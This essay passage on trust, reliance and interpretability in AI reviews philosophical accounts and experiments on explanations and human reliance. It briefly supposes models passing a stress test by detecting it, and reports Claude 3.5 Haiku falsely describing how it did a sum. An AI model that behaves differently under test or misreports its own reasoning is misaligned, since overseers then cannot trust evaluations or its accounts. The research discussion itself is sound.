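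Jacovi and colleagues describe a three-step test of how much of people's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure the trust, change how trustworthy the model really is, and measure the trust again. A larger change in trust indicates that more of it was warranted. Suppose doctors who disagree with a model accept its advice 80 percent of the time, and researchers then replace it with a much worse model without changing the interface. If the doctors still accept the advice just as often after many visible mistakes, something other than the model's ability is sustaining their trust.

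The test is hard to run because doctors may trust a model based on an honest report of its accuracy, and they would not immediately notice if it were secretly replaced with a worse one. Their trust would still be warranted if a new report would make them lose it, so researchers have to decide what evidence to show people and how long to wait. The test also raises an ethical problem. Trust requires real risk, but giving doctors a worse model when real patients are at risk would be indefensible. Researchers can avoid this by improving the model instead, which Jacovi and colleagues also allow.

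Many experiments on trust involve too little risk to test it. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets commonly used to study explanations of language-processing systems. They judged that only two or three involved tasks that take enough effort for people to depend on the system and have serious enough consequences if it is wrong. They argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

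The definition does not specify how a model's trustworthiness causes someone to trust it. This might happen because the person understands how the model works, or because they have seen its record of good results.

### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting as though it will do what one expects, as people do with alarm clocks and ropes. Most philosophers think that trusting a person involves something more, but they disagree about what.

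In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when things go wrong. They may feel disappointed by someone they merely relied on and betrayed by someone they trusted. Immanuel Kant's walks were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If he had slept late one day, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed but would have had no reason to feel let down. In her view, trust means relying on someone's goodwill, and Kant didn't take his walks out of goodwill toward the neighbours.

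Defining trust as reliance on goodwill does not fit every case. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well, and a con artist may rely on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

Katherine Hawley proposed that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but would have no right to feel betrayed if there were none one day, because nobody promised any. The motive for meeting a commitment does not matter on this account, so someone who keeps a promise only to protect their reputation has still met theirs.

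The Stanford entry also gives a counterexample to Hawley's account. A sailor whose ship had sunk trusted rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, because the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats while enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers followed their orders, and the sailor felt betrayed. Perhaps no single feature separates trust from reliance in every case.

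Researchers who study how people use AI usually make a different distinction: they treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and the two don't always match. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept an AI system's advice despite having reservations about the system.

Reliance is easier to observe than trust, but counting how often a person agrees with a model can be misleading. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may agree with an AI system only because their judgments overlap. If a doctor and a model give the same diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients, the doctor may have reached all 90 independently. The other ten patients are more informative, especially if the doctor wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

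### Whether people can trust a machine

Under Baier's definition, people can trust today's models only if the models are capable of goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) uses this and similar accounts to argue that reliability alone does not make a medical system one that people can trust. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Mark Ryan concluded in 2020 that AI cannot be trustworthy under the most common definitions because it has no emotions and cannot be responsible for what it does.

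Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intentions, but they still speak of trust because people attribute intentions to it and so may feel betrayed when it fails. This describes users' psychology accurately enough, but feeling betrayed does not show that someone has been wronged, since people can also feel betrayed by a car that won't start. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses trust in a broad sense, partly to match everyday speech, but acknowledges that talk of trustworthy AI may encourage people to treat machines as human.

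Simion and Kelp (2023) make a more direct case for trustworthy machines. They argue that an artefact's functions, some of which come from its design, create norms it ought to meet. On their account, an artefact is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet those obligations, and it doesn't need feelings or intentions. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, doubt that a tool can have the kind of obligations that trust requires. They hold that to trust something is to treat it as a person, so people can rely on a mere tool but not trust it.

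Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be safe partly because it had no agency and partly because it was honest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object that these claims are inconsistent, because honesty, like trust, makes sense only for something that people can appropriately treat as a person, which requires agency. They recommend arguing for the system's safety from its reliability, as one would with a calculator. They do not say whether an AI system could ever be a person. Anthropic avoids the inconsistency in its published principles for its model Claude by discussing Claude much as one would a person, although that attitude may be mistaken.

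Public standards use a broader notion of trustworthiness. *Update Opacity* (2026) notes that one international technical standard defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". This includes reliability, privacy and accountability, among other properties. It doesn't require goodwill, but many of the properties depend on the organisation that runs the system, since a model cannot compensate a patient or answer to a regulator.

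Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to treating trust as something developers can build into a system and certify. They describe trust as a moral relationship in which people accept vulnerability and others owe them honesty and respect. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On their account, someone who uses a model has indirect relationships with its developers, the organisation that deploys it and the lawmakers who regulate it. Calling the model itself trustworthy can hide what these people owe the user.

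This account explains distrust that better test scores would not remove. A community that has experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust even a system that has passed every audit. Amugongo and colleagues recommend that developers work with communities over a long period and record whom they consulted and how those people's values affected the design. They illustrate the approach with examples from healthcare and education.

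One reply is that trust in a model is only a matter of its reliability. Even if engineers could build a diagnostic model that really cared about patients, its concern would not help a doctor know when its diagnoses were wrong. The doctor would need accuracy figures and realistic probabilities, which would be just as useful if the model cared about nothing. On this view, talk of trust only encourages people to credit the model with motives it does not have.

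The reply is most convincing for a model that does one well-tested job, and less so for a language model, because users can give a language model tasks that nobody has tested. Even for the diagnostic model, someone chose which patients to include in the test and which results to publish, and most doctors and patients have to take those choices on trust. It may be clearest to say that people rely on the model and trust, or distrust, the people behind it. If a hospital promised, without checking, that its software worked for every skin type, patients could rightly feel betrayed by the hospital.

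Most of the argument about interpretability still holds under this way of speaking. Anyone who dislikes the phrase "trust in a model" can instead ask what someone needs to know before relying on the model.

### Why more trust is not always better

Misplaced trust was a problem long before modern machine learning. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on it to the early computer-based decision aids of the 1980s. Users of these aids often followed advice that was clearly wrong. Other operators trusted their systems too little and ignored correct information, which contributed to accidents.

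The most influential treatment is Lee and See's 2004 review of this research, *Trust in Automation*. Its goal is *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on a system in ways that violate the assumptions behind it, and disuse when people reject a system that could have helped them. Kraus and colleagues (2019) note in *The more you know* that drivers who trust an automated car too much endanger themselves and others on the road, while those who trust it too little may keep control when the car would drive more safely.

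A simple calculation shows why increasing trust can do harm. Suppose a doctor is right about a share d of cases when working alone, and a model is right about a share m. The doctor adopts the model's answer in a randomly chosen share r of cases and ignores it in the rest. The share of correct decisions is

(1 − r) × d + r × m

Suppose the doctor is right 80 percent of the time. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, raising r from 20 to 80 percent raises the share of correct decisions from 82 to 88 percent. If the model is right only 70 percent of the time, the same increase lowers the share from 78 to 72 percent. A training course that made doctors trust AI more would therefore help patients where the model is more accurate than the doctor and harm them where it is less accurate. The doctor could do better than either result by learning which cases the model handles well, as the lender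 did with the 50 percent model.

Calibrated trust and warranted trust usually occur together, but they are different. A user who trusts every model to be right 90 percent of the time has calibrated trust in a model that achieves 90 percent. That trust is not warranted, because it matches the model's accuracy only by luck and would stay the same if the model got worse.

Information about a system can help people calibrate their trust without changing what they do. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, people who received information about an expert system judged its reliability more accurately but were hardly more willing to take its advice. But in a 2008 study of a device that helped soldiers identify targets, people who knew how reliable the device was relied on it more than people who did not. They could know its reliability without knowing how it worked. Lee and See argue that trust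 guides reliance especially when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely.

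## Whether justified trust requires knowing how a model works

Some researchers argue, roughly, that people can justifiably trust a machine learning model just because they know it is reliable. On this view, interpretability is useful at most as one way of finding out how reliable a model is. Others reply that a doctor cannot tell from a model's good record whether to believe it about an unusual patient, or that some decisions are too serious to leave to a model nobody can understand.

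### Reasoning and results

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model's ability to keep a contract (the behaviour a person expects of it) can lead someone to trust it. People gain *intrinsic trust* if they understand how the model actually reaches its outputs and that process fits their idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic trust* comes from the model's results. Similarly, a patient might trust a doctor intrinsically because the doctor cites respected studies for her advice, or extrinsically because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

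A readable model is not enough for intrinsic trust. Someone with no medical training could follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease without knowing whether it uses the right criteria. But intrinsic trust does not require understanding the whole model. If you think the number of commas in a text should not affect a decision, learning that a model ignores commas gives you some reason to trust it, even if you don't understand the rest of its process.

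Extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues list three kinds: an expert's opinion, the model's record in use, and a test set. A record in use contains the most realistic cases, but nobody controls which cases turn up, and the right answers may never become known. With a test set, researchers can choose cases that suit a particular contract, such as equal accuracy for people of different races, but those cases may not resemble the ones the model will meet later. Either way, the labels have to be correct, the world must not have changed much since the data was collected, and a good score has to be evidence that the model can keep the contract.

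An expert who has seen how a model reasons can give other people grounds to trust it without seeing this themselves. If an engineer inspects a hospital's model and vouches for it, the engineer's trust is based on the model's reasoning, while the patients' trust is based only on the engineer's word. Most people who depend on models will never be able to inspect them. So even if justified trust required someone to understand the model, not everyone who trusts it would have to.

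On this account, interpretability is one route to warranted trust, and testing is another.

### The argument from access

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further, claiming that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient. Shen treats a model as a tool that turns inputs into outputs and has no motives of its own. On this view, whatever people want from a model, whether accuracy, fairness or privacy, is a matter of how it behaves.

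The argument sorts people by how much access they have to a model:

| Level | Access | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only in limited ways | What kinds of input and output it has |
| 2 | Can run it at will but not see inside | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see inside | What it has learned and how it decides |

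The same person may have level 2 access to a company's translation service and level 0 access to the model that picks the advertisements they see.

People with access can collect what Shen calls *behaviour certificates*. Each one pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model does. For example, if a model recognises a photograph but misclassifies a rotated copy, the conclusion is that it will probably misclassify other rotated photographs. Some certificates come from the model's design. Engineers can design a network so that shuffling its inputs never changes the output, and prove that it has this property. Shen suggests grading certificates on how well the conclusion follows from the evidence, how relevant it is to the contract, and how easily people can understand it. A mathematical proof might do very well on the first criterion and badly on the other two.

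A model's trustworthiness is then the probability that it will keep the contract, given all the certificates. In simplified notation, this is

P(S = 1 | B)

where S = 1 means that the model keeps the contract and B is the collection of certificates.

Suppose a hospital initially thinks a model is as likely as not to keep its contract. It puts the model through a stress test that 95 percent of good models pass, but so do 40 percent of bad ones. If the model passes, the probability that it will keep the contract rises to

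(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70

Inspecting the model's internals would enter the calculation in the same way, as further evidence about its behaviour. Shen therefore considers interpretability secondary, because it matters only through the certificates it produces, and people can produce those without it.

The case against necessity is short:

1. To decide whether to trust a model, people need to estimate how likely it is to keep the contract.
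2. Anyone who can run the model on any input and any task can gather the evidence for that estimate.
3. People can run a model this way without seeing inside it.
4. So they can decide whether to trust it without interpretability.

Shen argues that interpretability is also insufficient, because reading a complicated program does not show that it works. Programmers test their code even after checking it carefully. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Similarly, drugs that ought to work in theory must still go through trials.

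Shen claims less here than the paper's title suggests. Shen accepts that reading the model can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple, and claims only that running the model is necessary "on many real problems".

The second premise also needs qualifying. Testers can run a model on any input, but they still have to choose which inputs to try and find the correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. Shen acknowledges that testing a model well enough to trust it may take enormous effort.

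### Contracts that people can and cannot test

The argument is strongest when people can draw many cases from the situation they care about and can state exactly what they want. A hospital with thousands of recent scans and confirmed diagnoses can directly measure how well a model reads that hospital's scans. The results support a conclusion only about that hospital. Shen points out that a common mistake with early medical models was to assume that a model tested at one hospital would do well at another.

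Rare failures are expensive to rule out even when testing is possible. Suppose a model makes no dangerous errors in n independent test cases. The highest error rate p that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95 percent level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this is about 3/n. So 300 cases without a dangerous error show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. The hospital would need about 30,000 such cases to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

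Sometimes people cannot test the contract, either because the data won't exist until the model is in use or because the contract is as vague as "treat applicants fairly". Shen agrees that interpretability can help in these cases. Someone who understands a model can think up a revealing input without collecting data. They may also sense that the model is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates.

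In Shen's view, interpretability is particularly good at showing that a model will fail. One image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by detecting spoons, which often appeared in its pictures of sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier will do badly on sauce without a spoon. Showing that it will do well is harder, because a model can get many things right for good reasons and still have an unnoticed weakness.

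Shen recommends defining the contract first and then building a model to meet it, which is sensible when developers know what the contract should require. But the developers of the pneumonia model could not have written a contract about asthma unless they already suspected it was a problem.

Behavioural evidence is even weaker when models can detect a test. If 90 percent of bad models passed the hospital's stress test because they detected it, a pass would raise the probability that a model is good only from 50 to 51 percent.

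### Opaque tools in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Trials have often shown that theories about why a treatment should work were wrong. London therefore thought that careful evidence of a model's accuracy should matter more than an explanation of how it works.

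Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that people can be justified in believing a medical model's results if the process behind them is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, checks that small changes do not upset its results, and its history of success and failure. But they thought a reliable result was not enough to decide what a doctor should do, because someone still has to consider whether acting on it would be good for the patient.

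Everyday experience also supports this view. Shen notes that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with new pacemakers check their own pulse at first but gradually come to trust the device.

However, the comparison with drugs sets a high standard for models. In a drug trial, researchers assign treatment at random and measure what happens to patients. A test score usually measures only whether predictions match old records. A developer may also update a model every few weeks, while a pill's ingredients stay the same. The history of aspirin is a good reason to trust a model that has been through a comparable trial and has not changed since.

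Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the use of opaque models in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare when interpretable ones could replace them. Rudin also opposes the usual compromise of keeping the opaque model and explaining it afterward, arguing that this perpetuates bad practice and could do serious harm.

According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), one reason to treat high-stakes decisions differently is that even one mistake may be too many. Machine learning developed around tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing advertisements, where a single mistake hardly matters. The paper calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. During the California wildfires of 2018, for instance, Google replaced the US government's air quality index with a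 secret model from an outside company, so the public could not check how it worked.

Rudin doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision, and says most people in the field never try to build an interpretable model. When an interpretable model is just as accurate, her advice to use it sacrifices little and is hard to fault. Shen replies that in many important applications the best models are not transparent, and that a black box is more trustworthy than a transparent model if it fulfills the contract better.

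The seriousness of a mistake does not settle this dispute, because transparent models make mistakes too. Suppose a black box makes 2 errors per 1,000 cases and a transparent model makes 3. If nobody catches the black box's errors, the transparent model is safer only if its users catch more than a third of its errors without wrongly overruling it elsewhere. In general, if e_B is the black box's error rate and e_T is the transparent model's, the share of errors they have to catch is more than

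1 − e_B/e_T

Whether people catch errors by looking at a transparent model is something researchers can measure.

### Trusting a model with an unfamiliar case

Doctors are most likely to want advice about patients who puzzle them, and those patients may be unlike any in the model's tests. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) build on this problem in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, where they imagine a doctor who receives an intriguing diagnosis from a model that scored, say, 95 percent on a medical benchmark. Either a model with a sound grasp of disease or one that used shortcuts could get that score, so the doctor cannot tell from it which kind she is using.

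A doctor using a model to diagnose a patient could look up how it performed on similar patients. But which patients count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which she is using the model to find. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only something that persists inside the model from case to case can justify trusting it with a new case.

Some researchers use the term *sound circuitry* for the internal parts of a model that reflect the facts and connections of a subject closely enough to produce correct answers across some range of cases. An answer deserves trust only if the model contains such circuitry, activates it for the case at hand and applies it correctly, and if the circuitry controls the output.

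Their main medical example comes from Anthropic's research on its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests. They asked the model which other symptom to check for. Its leading answer was visual disturbances, a symptom of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia.

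The model might have learned only that these words tend to occur together. To find out, the researchers traced which of its internal features activated which others. Some of the features that led to the answer represented preeclampsia, which the question had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the main alternative diagnosis.

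This is better evidence than another correct answer, because it shows that the diagnosis influenced the output. But it concerns a single question, and Queloz and Beckmann say it supports only local trust, for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. They also emphasise that language models often have several mechanisms for the same task. In one study, a model had a circuit that correctly judged whether arguments were logically valid, but other mechanisms interfered when an argument's statements were implausible. Someone who found only the first circuit would trust the model too much. Evidence from inside a model therefore has to be extrapolated to new cases, just like evidence from its outputs.

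The argument shows that a reliable model must have something inside it that makes it reliable, but not that the doctor has to know what that is. Aspirin also works because of something that persists from one patient to the next, and people had good evidence that it worked long before they could identify the cause. The doctor could likewise ask whether the model has done well on many kinds of unusual case, and whether its answers change when relevant symptoms change but not when the wording changes in irrelevant ways. Queloz and Beckmann accept that such tests are informative, though not conclusive. Shen's view allows for them too, because it permits any test of behaviour, not just past scores.

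The argument is stronger against someone whose only evidence is a score. In another study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did this reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who happened to appear mostly in one kind of review. Swapping one name for another often reversed the classification, and anyone able to run the model could have tried this.

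If a laboratory test can confirm the diagnosis, the doctor may not have to decide how far to trust the model. She can treat its answer as a suggestion and order the test. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want researchers to put more effort into this kind of verification, in which qualified experts check a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They think people can rely on a system they don't understand if it performs consistently and they can verify its outputs. Verification is less helpful to a judge deciding whether to release someone, because no test can confirm beforehand whether the person will reoffend.

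### Raising trust and calibrating it

Many experiments on explanations ask whether they increase trust. An explanation can do so without helping anyone distinguish good advice from bad. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them. The numbers below are invented:

| | Correct advice accepted (out of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
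| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Informative explanation | 64 | 6 | 70 |

A persuasive explanation makes people accept more of a model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. An informative explanation makes them accept more correct advice and less wrong advice, as calibrated trust requires. A researcher who counted only how often people accepted advice would prefer the persuasive explanation. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it includes cases the model gets wrong or compares a good model with a bad one.

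In an early and much-cited experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They chose the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

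At this point 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw explanations from LIME, which highlighted the parts of each photograph that mattered most to the prediction. Afterward only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

Trust fell, as it should have, but the explanations may not be the only reason. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. It also did not include a good classifier, so the result does not show that students would have kept their trust in one. Almost anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, but a misleading pattern in a blood test would be harder to recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues also reported that explanations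 helped people choose between models, which is closer to a test of whether trust is well calibrated.

### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested transparency with tighter controls, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

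The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, including $350,000 for every bathroom, and the other half saw a black box. The remaining participants had no model. On ordinary apartments, all versions of the model made the same predictions, so any difference in how people responded had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

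People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by that standard this version was the most interpretable. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model's estimates for these apartments were better than their own.

The researchers also included two apartments that they expected the model to overprice. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't adjust for this unusual combination, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both groups' estimates for it differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts,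 but people who could see the weights made larger errors about the actual price.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave very similar results. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned about the model. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange layouts. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom received a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse than people who saw the black box when there was no message, but the two groups did not differ significantly when there was one.

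These results cast doubt on the idea that users of a transparent model will catch its errors. The participants were not experts, though, and a doctor with years of training might notice an odd case despite the extra numbers. The researchers also used the model's weights to work out which apartments it would get wrong. Transparency may be more useful to someone with time to look for weaknesses before a model goes into use than to someone who has to judge one case after another.

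The experiments also suggest some simple changes. Users could make their own estimate before seeing the model's, and software could warn them about unusual cases and hide the model's weights until they ask for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend testing these ideas before relying on them.

### Studies of explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies to see whether people have more trust in AI systems that are easier to explain. The average correlation was about 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so explainability accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

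The narrow interval is for the average correlation, but correlations vary widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report a variance of 0.009 between the studies' underlying correlations, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, most lie between roughly 0 and 0.4. An organisation that adds explanations to its system could therefore see a moderate rise in trust or none.

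The average also calls for caution. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies, yet they describe 30 of the 90 as measuring trust through methods such as interviews and observation. More importantly, a positive correlation is not always desirable, because trust ought to fall when an explanation reveals that a model is bad. The analysis measured how much people trusted the systems but did not compare that trust with how well the systems worked. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and others, who wrote in 2022 that interpretable models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them" and may well create distrust.

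People's trust can also depend on things an explanation does not mention. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it, not a company seeking profit.

Poor explanations may be part of the problem. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. Explanations that adapt as the user interacts with them did the most to help users understand a system, but they were the least common type.

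Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared several types of explanation. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices in the Netherlands with the help of a random forest, and assigned each person to one of four groups. One group received no explanations, and another saw how much each feature of the house contributed to the prediction. The other two received *counterfactual explanations*, which describe changes to the input that would change the output. A single-point version might read, "If the living area were 20 square metres smaller, the predicted price would be €50,000 lower." An interval version gives a range for the change in living area, such as 18 to 25 square metres.

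In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's prediction, with an explanation in some groups, and then estimated the true price. People who received intervals made significantly smaller errors than people who received no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect. In the next 20 trials, participants guessed what the model would predict, and no group did better than another. The interval group may therefore have understood the model better in some way that did not help them predict it, or they may just have stayed closer to its estimates.

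In the last 30 trials, participants decided whether they or the model should estimate the price. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card, so the choice carried a small risk. People who had received intervals chose the model more often than people who had received no explanation. The difference disappeared in trials where the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Röber and colleagues also found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, so the evidence that intervals are better than the other two is weak.

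Relying on the model usually made sense in this study, because people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves. But every participant used the same model, and intervals might have increased reliance just as much if it had been much worse. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted.

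### Convincing explanations that are false

People tend to find an explanation convincing if it is simple and agrees with what they already believe, but an explanation can do both without describing the model accurately. Shen calls this a second trust problem, since anyone who uses an explanation to decide whether to trust a model first has to decide whether to trust the explanation.

Post-hoc methods such as LIME explain a complicated model with a simpler one. Shen quotes Rudin, who wrote that such explanations "must be wrong" because a perfectly accurate one would be identical to the original model. Afroogh and colleagues add that if the simpler model matched the original completely, there would be no black box left to explain.

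This goes a little too far, because an explanation can leave out a lot and still be true. For example, the statement "Changing this applicant's age would not change the result" explains very little about how a lender's model works, but it may be correct, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Problems arise when people mistake an approximation of the model for its actual mechanism.

A simple model can match the original model on every available case and still give the wrong reason for its predictions. In the earlier fruit example, redness and softness are always equal. If the original model uses only softness, a simple model that uses only redness will agree with it about every piece of fruit. The grower would conclude that the original model judges ripeness by colour, find this sensible, and discover the mistake only when the new green variety arrived.

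Language models can produce false explanations of how they reached an answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway computed a rough answer of about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

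The explanation is convincing because it describes a correct way to add. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal anything wrong. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a model may use separate mechanisms to do a task and to explain it.

A model that explains a task well may not even be able to do it. In another study they cite, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme. Asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

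Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, warn that unreliable interpretation methods create a false sense of security, and propose that researchers test the methods as thoroughly as they test models. For example, a method should give similar explanations for similar inputs, and it should give the correct explanation in artificial cases where researchers already know what the model is doing.

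They also recommend that experts review explanations without knowing their source. In a study of an inherited heart disease, an interpretation method ranked genes and combinations of genes by their apparent importance. Biologists then reviewed the top candidates mixed with lower-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. If they had found the random candidates just as plausible, their approval of the top ones would have meant little.

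Blind review protects against experts who can think of a reason for anything, but it cannot show that an explanation matches what the model did. A panel of mathematicians would presumably approve Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. Researchers had to examine the calculation inside the model to show that the account was false. The account of the preeclampsia answer is more credible because the answer changed when researchers suppressed the features involved in that account.

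## The case for trusting a model that errs where humans err

People who cannot check how a model reasons can still check where it goes wrong and compare its mistakes with their own. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* uses this comparison to support one kind of trust, the willingness to give up control to a model. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether to hand over control depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many.
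2. If a model errs only where people also err, letting it decide alone has no expected cost.
3. If it errs where people are right, human supervision may always have an advantage.
4. So people have reason to hand control to the first kind of model and to keep supervising the second.

Lipton stated the condition loosely. In the 2016 version, the model "tends" to make mistakes in the same regions as people. The 2018 version tightens this to "only those kinds of inputs", but that is still too weak. Suppose a radiologist misreads 40 of 100 blurry scans and no others. A model that misreads 90 of the blurry scans and no others errs only on the kind of scan the radiologist does, but replacing the radiologist with it would add 50 mistakes. The second step holds if the condition applies to individual cases, so that the radiologist also misreads every scan the model misreads.

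### Errors that only one of them makes

Suppose a person and a model judge the same test cases. Let a be the share that both get wrong, b the share that only the model gets wrong, and c the share that only the person gets wrong. The person's error rate is a + c and the model's is a + b, so replacing the person with the model changes the error rate by

(a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

Lipton's condition is b = 0, which makes the change −c, so the error rate cannot rise. But the error rate also falls whenever b is smaller than c, even if the model makes many mistakes that a person would not.

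Suppose a human gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Model A gets 80 wrong, all of which the human also got wrong. Model B gets 50 wrong, only 10 of which the human also got wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 80 | 10 |
| Only the model wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Only the human wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Errors if the model decides alone | 80 | 50 |
| Errors with an ideal reviewer | 80 | 10 |

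The ideal reviewer in the last row picks the right answer whenever either the human or the model has it. Only Model A meets Lipton's condition, but Model B makes 30 fewer errors on its own and 70 fewer with an ideal reviewer. Lipton claimed only that people lose nothing by handing decisions to a model like A, which is true. But someone who used the condition to choose between the two models would pick A, the less accurate model.

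Ordinary test scores do not include b and c, because they do not record how people did on the same cases. Researchers can measure both by giving people the same test, without looking inside the model. Proving that b is zero is harder. If a model makes no errors of its own in 1,000 cases, b is probably below about 0.3 percent, but it may not be zero.

### When review is worth its cost

Real reviewers miss some of a model's errors and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Suppose a reviewer corrects a share q of the errors that only the model makes. The reviewer also overrules the model in a share w of the cases where it is right and the human would have been wrong. If an error costs L and reviewing a case costs k, review pays when

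q × b − w × c > k/L

Suppose the reviewer of Model B corrects 20 of the 40 errors that only the model makes, but wrongly overrules it in 9 of the 90 cases where only the human would be wrong. Together they make 50 − 20 + 9 = 39 errors, 11 fewer than the model alone. If each error costs $1,000 and each review costs $5, the organisation spends $5,000 on review to avoid $11,000 of harm. If each error costs only $200, the same spending avoids only $2,200. If the reviewer wrongly overruled the model in 27 of the 90 cases, the total would rise to 57 errors, which would be worse than no review even if review were free.

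With Model A, b is zero, so a reviewer who knows no more than the original human can only do harm. This supports Lipton's view that people can stop supervising such a model.

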